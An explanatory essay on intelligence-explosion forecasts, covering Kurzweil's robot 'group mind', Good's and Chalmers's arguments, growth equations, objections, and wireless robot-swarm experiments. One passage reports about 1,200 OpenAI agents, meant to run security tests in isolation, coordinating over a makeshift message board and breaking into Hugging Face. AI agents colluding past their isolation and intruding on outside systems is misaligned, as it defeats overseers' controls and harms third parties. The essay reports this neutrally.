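# Could superintelligent AI systems form robot collectives by wireless link? The case for an intelligence explosion and the doubts about it

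## What the forecast claims, and the terms it uses

Some forecasts predict that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will exceed human intelligence, redesign themselves at a growing pace, copy what they learn into one another, and act through many robots that wireless links join into a single mind far beyond a human's. Parts of this forecast are older than the technology. In the University of Maryland's *When Robots Put Their Heads Together*, Michael Otte, an engineer who connects robots wirelessly into swarms, traces the "group mind" back at least to the 1930 novel *Last and First Men*. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway machine self-improvement in 1965.

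The American inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the parts of the forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that two machines, or a million, could join to become one and then separate again. He expected machines to pool their memories, gain access to their own source code, and redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, while nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) let them manipulate physical matter. In a Scientific American article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave an example of their advantage over people. Someone who has learned French cannot download it to a friend, but a machine could pass on what it had learned to billions of others at once.

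The forecast runs together claims of quite different sorts. Some of them concern radio engineering, some the organisation of work, some economics, and any one could be true while its neighbour is false. Five need separate tests:

1. A wireless link can carry enough for robots to think as one.
2. Machines can copy what one of them learns to all the others.
3. Many copies together outperform one.
4. AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration.
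5. The acceleration extends to robots and factories.

Kurzweil's full forecast requires all five, but weaker versions require fewer. If AI research accelerated but the wireless link could not carry enough data, the result would be very capable software in data centres and robots that still worked as separate machines. Those robots could still form a robot collective, which is any group of robots that exchange data and act on shared information or a shared plan, whether or not they have a single mind.

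Two of the claims contain the word "enough", and nobody can settle either without numbers. For a wireless link, those numbers are bandwidth, which is how much data the link carries each second, and latency, which is the delay before a message arrives. The two are easy to confuse. Kurzweil points out that machine signals travel at close to the speed of light, at least three million times as fast as signals in a mammal's brain, which travel at about a hundred metres per second. That comparison applies only to the part of latency that comes from distance, and not to bandwidth.

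### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual fields. A chess program does not qualify because it has only one field. It is less clear whether a group can qualify. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. He noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) does allow for groups and distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

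A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain. Running ten thousand times faster than a human brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours would then equal forty thousand hours of thought at human speed, or about four and a half years without sleep.

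A collective superintelligence is a group of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. The Lifeboat Foundation gives firms, work teams and academic communities as familiar examples of the same principle at an ordinary level. A research organisation of many millions of human-level AI systems might meet Bostrom's standard if it outdid every present institution in most subjects. A collective superintelligence does best on work that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better will improve it.

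Quality superintelligence means the ability to do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, which makes it harder to picture. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals. Neither a dog given a thousand years nor a thousand dogs working together could follow a geometry proof.

The quality of thinking differs from the number of thinkers, as a chess game described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) shows. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Speed also differs from numbers. The guide to Bostrom's book gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finishes ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side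 finish only a little sooner than one.

Forecasters often combine the three forms of superintelligence without saying so. Kurzweil, for example, asks what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and worked a thousand times faster, which combines collective, quality and speed superintelligence. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so the differences matter most early on. But evidence for one form is not by itself evidence for the others, and a forecast about robots that act as one mind depends most on the collective form.

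### Weights, agents and policies

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the answer on. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. A common rule turns negative sums into zero, so a unit using that rule passes on zero. The network stores what it has learned in all its weights together, not in any single unit, and a large network has billions of weights.

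Training sets the values of the weights. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers call such a procedure a learning algorithm, and The New Yorker's profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, describes the search for these algorithms as much of his life's work. The finished weights are a list of numbers in a file, which matters to the forecast because anyone with the file can make an exact copy and run it on another machine. Brains cannot be copied this way because each represents concepts in its own way rather than in a standard format, a point of Bostrom's that *SRG 4* summarises.

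An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as running code, reads the result, and chooses again. Two agents with identical weights can behave differently because they started with different instructions and have seen different results. Copying an agent's weights halfway through a job therefore does not copy what it has found out on that job. Its notes and results must also be copied, or further training must incorporate them into the weights.

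In robotics, a policy is the learned controller that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. For example, the policy for an arm that picks up cups takes in a camera image and the joint angles, and sends commands to the motors many times a second. A policy is often a neural network, with weights that an engineer can copy. Engineers have to test whether the copy works in a robot with different joints and a different camera.

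### What machines can send each other

When people speak of robots "sharing a mind", they may have in mind any of three quite different exchanges.

Engineers can spread one neural network over several robots, so that each robot runs some of its units. The robots then send each other by wireless the numbers that would normally pass between layers inside one computer. Otte's swarm works this way. The University of Maryland describes the swarm's robots as sharing data and working out a response as a single distributed computer. This type of exchange comes closest to Kurzweil's machines that join to become one.

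Machines can instead send copies of their weights, or of the experience from which they learned those weights. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes thousands of identical digital agents that look at thousands of different datasets and then average their weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and learning raises it to 0.54 in one and lowers it to 0.48 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each is now influenced by the data the other saw. The copies must have the same layout, because otherwise their weights do not correspond. Machines of different designs can still share recorded experience, such as a log, a map or a video, but the receiver has to learn from it. New Statesman described RoboEarth, one scheme for pooling such records, as a World Wide Web for robots.

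The systems could also exchange ordinary messages, such as a position, a warning, a plan or a paragraph of text. AI agents already do this in large numbers, sometimes without permission. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

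The three exchanges differ in how much data the link must carry and how quickly. A full copy of a network with ten billion weights, at two bytes each, is 160 billion bits, which a wireless link of 100 million bits per second would carry in about 27 minutes. A robot can easily wait that long for a new skill. A message of a thousand characters would take less than a thousandth of a second on the same link. Inner signals have to cross the link every time the network runs. If a robot's controller runs fifty times a second, the whole trip and all the computing have to fit into 20 milliseconds. Latency can therefore rule out a shared network on a link that is fast enough for copying.

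What the robots share also determines the kind of collective they form. Robots that share one network's inner signals come closest to a single mind with many bodies, and that mind loses a part when the link fails. Robots that copy weights are many complete minds with the same training. Each keeps working when the link fails, and they begin to diverge as soon as they learn from different things. Machines that exchange messages are more like a firm, whose members may differ in design and can misunderstand one another. Bostrom, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, similarly distinguishes a loosely integrated collective superintelligence from a unified super-intellect. Gardner (2025) reports a Cambridge researcher's view that the field should aim for collectives of diverse, specialised robots that depend on each other, rather than independent robots that all run the same general "brain".

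This is why demonstrations need careful labels. A swarm that shares internal signals wirelessly is evidence about the link, a skill transferred between robots is evidence about copying, and a team of agents that divides up a job by text message is evidence about teamwork. News reports may well describe all three as a hive mind.

### Fast progress, explosive progress and physical production

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. They contrast it with the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. The difference shows up in the doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double. Under steady progress, a quantity that doubles every twelve months grows sixteenfold in four years. If progress accelerates so that the doublings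 take twelve months, then six, then three, then one and a half, the same growth takes less than two years.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would drive such a rise. In RSI, each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. The term covers more than a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes loops that run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. More AI involvement in research does not by itself show that this is happening. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term even more broadly, including cases where people do almost all of the work, where AI builds an entirely new system, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

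Feedback loops often fade, so recursive self-improvement (RSI) can occur without causing an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved time for researchers, including those at Xerox working on the next copier, but the resulting feedback loop died out almost at once. The same could happen with AI. If one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, that generation managed only a further 50 per cent improvement, and the gains went on halving, performance would never reach five times the starting level.

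Ord observes that several recent models of RSI track how efficiently AI labour runs, while holding its ability at about the human level. This kind of growth produces more workers or faster ones, and he calls it an efficiency explosion or labour explosion to distinguish it from a rise in intelligence itself. In Bostrom's terms, it leads towards speed and collective superintelligence, but quality superintelligence would need something more.

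Cognitive ability can rise inside existing computers. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. Robots also need metal, motors, batteries and somewhere to be assembled. Writers on the subject therefore treat the industrial explosion, a self-reinforcing rise in physical production as robots and factories make more of both, as a separate event. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) places it in a world where cognitive capabilities have already greatly increased.

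## Good's 1965 argument and the growth models that followed

Of the five claims in the forecast, the one with the most detailed theory behind it is that AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. The theory begins with I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for what would happen next takes only a few lines, which break down into these steps:

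1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. An intelligence explosion would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, hardly anyone would dispute step 2, and step 3 follows from them. Good did not spell out step 4, but Ord points out that the argument assumes it. The conclusion depends mostly on this step. The definition allows for a machine whose successor is only slightly better or takes fifty years to build.

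Good nevertheless thought the explosion unquestionable. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, but the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the full sentence. Good also wrongly predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but the error doesn't undermine his argument, which concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

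### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

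1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. All three hold only without what he calls defeaters, which include disasters, resource shortages and a decision not to build such systems.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He based the second premise on the fact that people can usually improve a program once they have it. If a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, a better algorithm or longer training would probably produce something more intelligent. Brain emulation is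 an exception, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original.

The third premise is Good's argument. Suppose that the first AI+ builds a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, which builds another, and so on. The sequence will reach AI++ only if the gains stay large enough. Chalmers therefore needs his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place for an opponent to attack.

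Whether machines that design their successors reach superintelligence depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

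Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis only briefly. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He adds that the thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even with diminishing returns, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would produce some of the same effects. He later expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on the thesis.

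### Growth as an equation

Since the proportionality thesis is a claim about quantities, one can write it as an equation and ask what follows. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising. The standard model, which Ord takes as his starting point, is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The power r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement.

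| r | If A doubles, improvement becomes | Growth of A over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | a straight line |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as fast | quadratic, which is slower than exponential |
| 1 | twice as fast | exponential, with a fixed doubling time |
| 2 | four times as fast | hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ord calls any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date "singular growth". Chalmers's steady 10 per cent per generation is less extreme, and would be ordinary exponential growth if every generation took the same time.

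Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then. It could still be the best description of much of the rise, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of an animal population that later runs short of food.

Whether r is above or below 1 depends on how research works. Several recent models of RSI borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

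dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents "fishing out", in which ideas become harder to find once earlier researchers have found the easy ones.

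With a fixed number of human researchers, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the actual exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

AI researchers change the equation because better technology produces more of them. If A now measures how efficiently an AI system uses computing power, and C is the computing power available, then the amount of AI labour is L = CA. A program that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many workers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

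dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

So r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β. If efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles with it, and research goes 2^λ times as fast. But ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling would take 2^β times as long for a workforce of the old size. Growth speeds up if the gain from the larger workforce outweighs the added difficulty. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a fixed number of human researchers gives r = 0.6, while AI researchers give r = 1.2. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, AI researchers give r = 0.8, and there is no explosion.

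This result depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that AI does all the research, the supply of chips stays fixed, and experiments do not compete with AI workers for those chips. The model describes an efficiency explosion, which Ord distinguishes from a rise in intelligence itself. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

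Double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, lies between exponential and singular growth. It occurs if dA/dt = A log A, and A then grows without limit but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this version, despite his association with the word "singularity". He thought he could already see it in long-run data, and he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

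### Returns on reinvested cognitive work

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same problem as a question about returns on investment. An AI system can use its cognitive work to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more cognitive work. The outcome depends on how much additional cognitive work each investment makes possible.

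He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

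Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI in these terms:

- Below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that an AI which invests an amount of work w in itself gains only the logarithm of w. With w = 1,000, the first gain is about 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its original investment and tries again, it gets about 6.915. Further attempts add almost nothing.
- Slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI does a growing share of the world's work, and the economy moves gradually to a faster exponential rate, perhaps doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.
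- Well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. An AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more computing power, and improves a great deal before anyone has had time to build a new chip factory.

History contains evidence for all three. Exponential increases in computing power have given chess programs only linear gains in rating, which suggests a fizzle. However, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, and better algorithms later allowed Deep Rybka 3 to reach 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers doubles roughly every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Evolution suggests the opposite, since it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

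Yudkowsky expects high returns, but he does not think choosing a favourite curve from this list can settle the matter. The observations are all true, and they concern different kinds of investment. He proposed that researchers build a causal model that accounts for all of them, and presented this as an open problem.

The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, as well as on the multiplication factor. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile appeared late, when fragments of split atoms broke down further. Without them the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. With them the factor was 1.0006 and the reaction grew, but slowly, because it depended on the late neutrons. A pile that reached 1.0006 on its immediate neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second, solely because each turn of the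 loop would have been shorter.

### Improvement that comes in rounds

Ord calls the time one turn of the loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of chain reactions, populations and diseases. The equation dA/dt = kA^r leaves this time out and treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI system gained a little capability every instant and immediately used it to improve again. In practice, developers design and train a system, then use it to develop its successor, and they get no benefit from the successor until it exists.

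To represent this, Ord replaces the continuous equation with a rule for discrete rounds. In each round, a system of capability A produces a successor of capability A + f(A), where f(A) is the gain. This changes the result greatly. For example, suppose the gain is A², A starts at 2, and time is measured in units of six months.

In the continuous model, dA/dt = A² and the solution is A = 2/(1 − 2t). Capability reaches 4 after a month and a half and 8 after two and a quarter months. It becomes infinite at t = 1/2, three months from the start.

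If the same rule operates in six-month rounds, A is still 2 after three months, when the continuous model has already reached infinity. At six months A is 2 + 4 = 6, at twelve months it is 6 + 36 = 42, and at eighteen months it is 42 + 1,764 = 1,806. A is always finite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true if the gain grew much faster than A².

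This path is still extremely fast. Capability rises about 900-fold in a year and a half, as three rounds multiply it by 3, 7 and 43. The next round would multiply it by 1,807 and take it past three million, two years after the start. Knowing that the process was not singular would hardly reassure anyone trying to control it.

Rounds can produce singular growth only if they keep getting shorter. Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

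- The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years and that AI systems take over the design of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many finish within 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

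The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds do not have to double for this to work. If the first round takes two years and the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. Those times shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first thousand rounds take about 15 years and the first million about 29. If the machines in round n are instead n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds take only about 3.3 years. The total is therefore finite only if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

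The size of the gains hardly matters by comparison. Ord describes one loop in which A is multiplied by 2^A every time, but the generation time falls as 1/n and the loop is not singular. Another loop has a gain of only 1/n at each step, yet it is singular because its generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, takes months. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and loops that run through robots and factories have their own delays. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects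 them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

A minimum generation time turns singular growth into exponential growth. Suppose every doubling in Solomonoff's example takes at least a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before. After that, speeds double once a month, which multiplies them about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers a sequence of this kind plausible for AI as a whole. Growth would begin at its human-driven exponential rate, accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened the rounds, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off at some ceiling.

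The distinction also limits what measurements can show. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, but a person using the standard equation might conclude that it was heading for infinity. A measured acceleration of AI research is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but it cannot show what kind of growth is under way. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

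### Objections and replies

François Chollet, an AI researcher, disputed the idea of intelligence that the argument starts from. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Florent Crivello, reproduces a summary of Chollet's 2017 essay, in which he argues that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment is what currently limits it. He adds, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), that the brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that move. If he is right, improving the "brain" of an AI system would soon stop helping, because the rest of the system would hold it back.

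Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also pointed to the rapid recent progress of Go programs, which had not required anything like a self-improving AI.

Chollet and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the fact that people developed agriculture, science and computers without any significant change in their brains. Chollet thinks this shows how much civilisation contributes. Yudkowsky thinks it shows what people achieved without being able to use their discoveries to improve their brains, as an AI system could improve its own. The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since chimpanzees share the planet with people but have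 not built a civilisation. However, it concerns a single step between species, and human brains needed many thousands of years of accumulated culture before they produced a computer. Chollet's objection therefore counts more against the speed of an intelligence explosion than against its possibility.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that claims like this need very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth does not supply it. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected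 that it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

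Jones's equation already allows for this decline through β, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. While research productivity in the chip industry was falling, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022 because companies kept adding researchers and money. AI could supply the researchers, but not the factories or the money to build them. The decline Thorstad describes is real, but the drug and chip figures cannot show whether it would outweigh a workforce that grows with every improvement.

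Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Such a limit on research would rule out singular growth but still allow a great deal of disruption. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

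Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. For chess and Go, this conclusion depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which, as Ord explains, is the logarithm of a more basic measure. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and the data fit both descriptions equally well.

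Thorstad has the stronger argument about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that the thesis would hold through dozens of generations. The comparison also isn't about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers claimed only that the case for an explosion deserved an answer. He thought that if anything prevented one, it would most likely be a decision by people or AI systems not to go ahead.

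The dispute about Elo ratings is part of a wider problem, the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that the argument can do without the concept of intelligence. It needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He says the strength of such links is an open question. An explosion in programming ability might advance science a great deal without adding much wisdom.

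Ord's partial answer is that taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line but cannot remove singular growth, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. Other changes of scale can remove it. For example, if a system makes one mistake in ten tasks, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, its performance measured by the average number of tasks between mistakes could go to infinity. That would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on how long a person would take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on METR's kind of computer task, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

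Everyone in the debate accepts that there are physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers answers that a limit matters only if it is close, and that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest intelligence that physics allows. His argument makes it likely that intelligence can rise above the human level, but it does not show that an explosion would reach the physical limits. Ord observes that growth could stop far short of them because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data have lower limits of their own.

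Experiments impose another kind of limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents were better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test took the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as physical experiments are, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times quicker, as they might be in software. With slow tests, the agent Luuk classed as superintelligent finished almost nine times as fast as the ordinary one, but still spent nearly all of its time waiting for results. Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, so the simulation cannot show whether a more intelligent agent would invent a shorter one.

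## A swarm of small robots that shares one neural network by infrared

Whether robots could join into one, as Kurzweil imagined, depends first on the link between them. *An emergent group mind across a swarm of robots* (Otte, 2018) describes a single neural network spread over as many as 316 robots, which passed the network's internal signals to one another by infrared light. This was a very literal attempt to join robot minds without wires.

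### How the group mind worked

Otte used Kilobots, simple robots 3.3 centimetres tall. Each has one light sensor that gives a single brightness reading, so a robot on its own cannot tell a picture from a bright spot. A Kilobot sends messages to nearby robots by bouncing infrared light off the ground, as the University of Maryland's *It takes a swarm* explains. Each message holds only nine bytes and has a range of 10 centimetres, according to *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022), an experiment in which 100 Kilobots had to choose between two options. The robots move at about one centimetre a second.

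The robots did not know in advance which patterns they would have to recognise. Otte uploaded the patterns, and the response to each, after he had set the robots out. The procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. Each robot chose a random identity number different from its neighbours' numbers and calibrated its light sensor.
2. It found out which robots were in range and linked its own few units to theirs, giving each link a random weight. The layout of the network therefore depended on where the robots happened to stand.
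3. Otte projected the training patterns onto the swarm. Each robot recorded only the brightness at its own position.
4. For each pattern, the robots passed the outputs of their units to their neighbours. They then sent error signals back along the same links, and each robot adjusted its own weights. This is backpropagation, the standard way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error.
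5. A robot stopped training when its own error fell below 5 per cent.

After training, each robot fed its current light reading into the network, received the whole network's output, and looked up its own part in it. The swarm learned to form a smiley face when it recognised a peace symbol and a frowning face when it recognised a biohazard symbol. A robot's starting position determined whether it became part of an eye or the mouth. According to the University of Maryland, the robots formed these faces only roughly.

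Some messages never arrived, and robots that missed them fell behind in training. Otte therefore had each robot attach a count of its training rounds to every signal, and pause if it got more than 100 rounds ahead of its neighbours. The swarm could then learn only as fast as its slowest members. Otte, who told the University of Maryland that a swarm is "only as strong as its weakest individual", thought the delay worthwhile because one badly trained robot could spoil the whole group's response.

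Movement caused a more serious problem, because a robot that drives out of range takes its units with it and breaks the network. Otte trained the swarm to treat plain grey light as an instruction to continue training. When the network's answer changed to something else, a robot waited for a set time before moving, in case the answer was a mistake. It also broadcast the answer so that its neighbours would join in. From then on the robots had a shared decision and a role each, but no shared network, since the network worked only while they stood still.

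Otte's experiments are good evidence that a neural network can learn and run across hundreds of machines over a poor wireless link. They are much weaker evidence that joining robots makes them more intelligent, since one camera and a small neural network could also tell two symbols apart. Joining the robots mainly let them sense and recognise patterns far larger than any one of them.

### What newer swarms have added

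Two recent projects use a different design, called a neural cellular automaton, in which every robot runs a copy of the same small network. Each robot, or cell, holds a short list of numbers and repeatedly updates them using their current values and its neighbours' numbers. The robots still send each other the network's internal signals.

Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, built cubes that together identify the shape they form. Each cube holds 28 numbers, seven of which are scores for the possible shapes: plane, chair, car, table, house, guitar or boat. About every three seconds, it exchanges its numbers with the cubes it touches and runs its neural network again. The team tested four shapes made of 26 to 197 cubes, three times each. In every test, all the cubes settled on the correct shape after about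 70 seconds.

These cubes do not move, and they communicate through electrical contacts instead of by radio. The links were still unreliable, so Moreno and colleagues had to send each message five times. When they switched off up to 15 per cent of the cubes at random, the plane and the boat still worked well, but the guitar did not, because a single inactive cube in its neck could cut the network in two. A scaled-down table was also misidentified as a chair.

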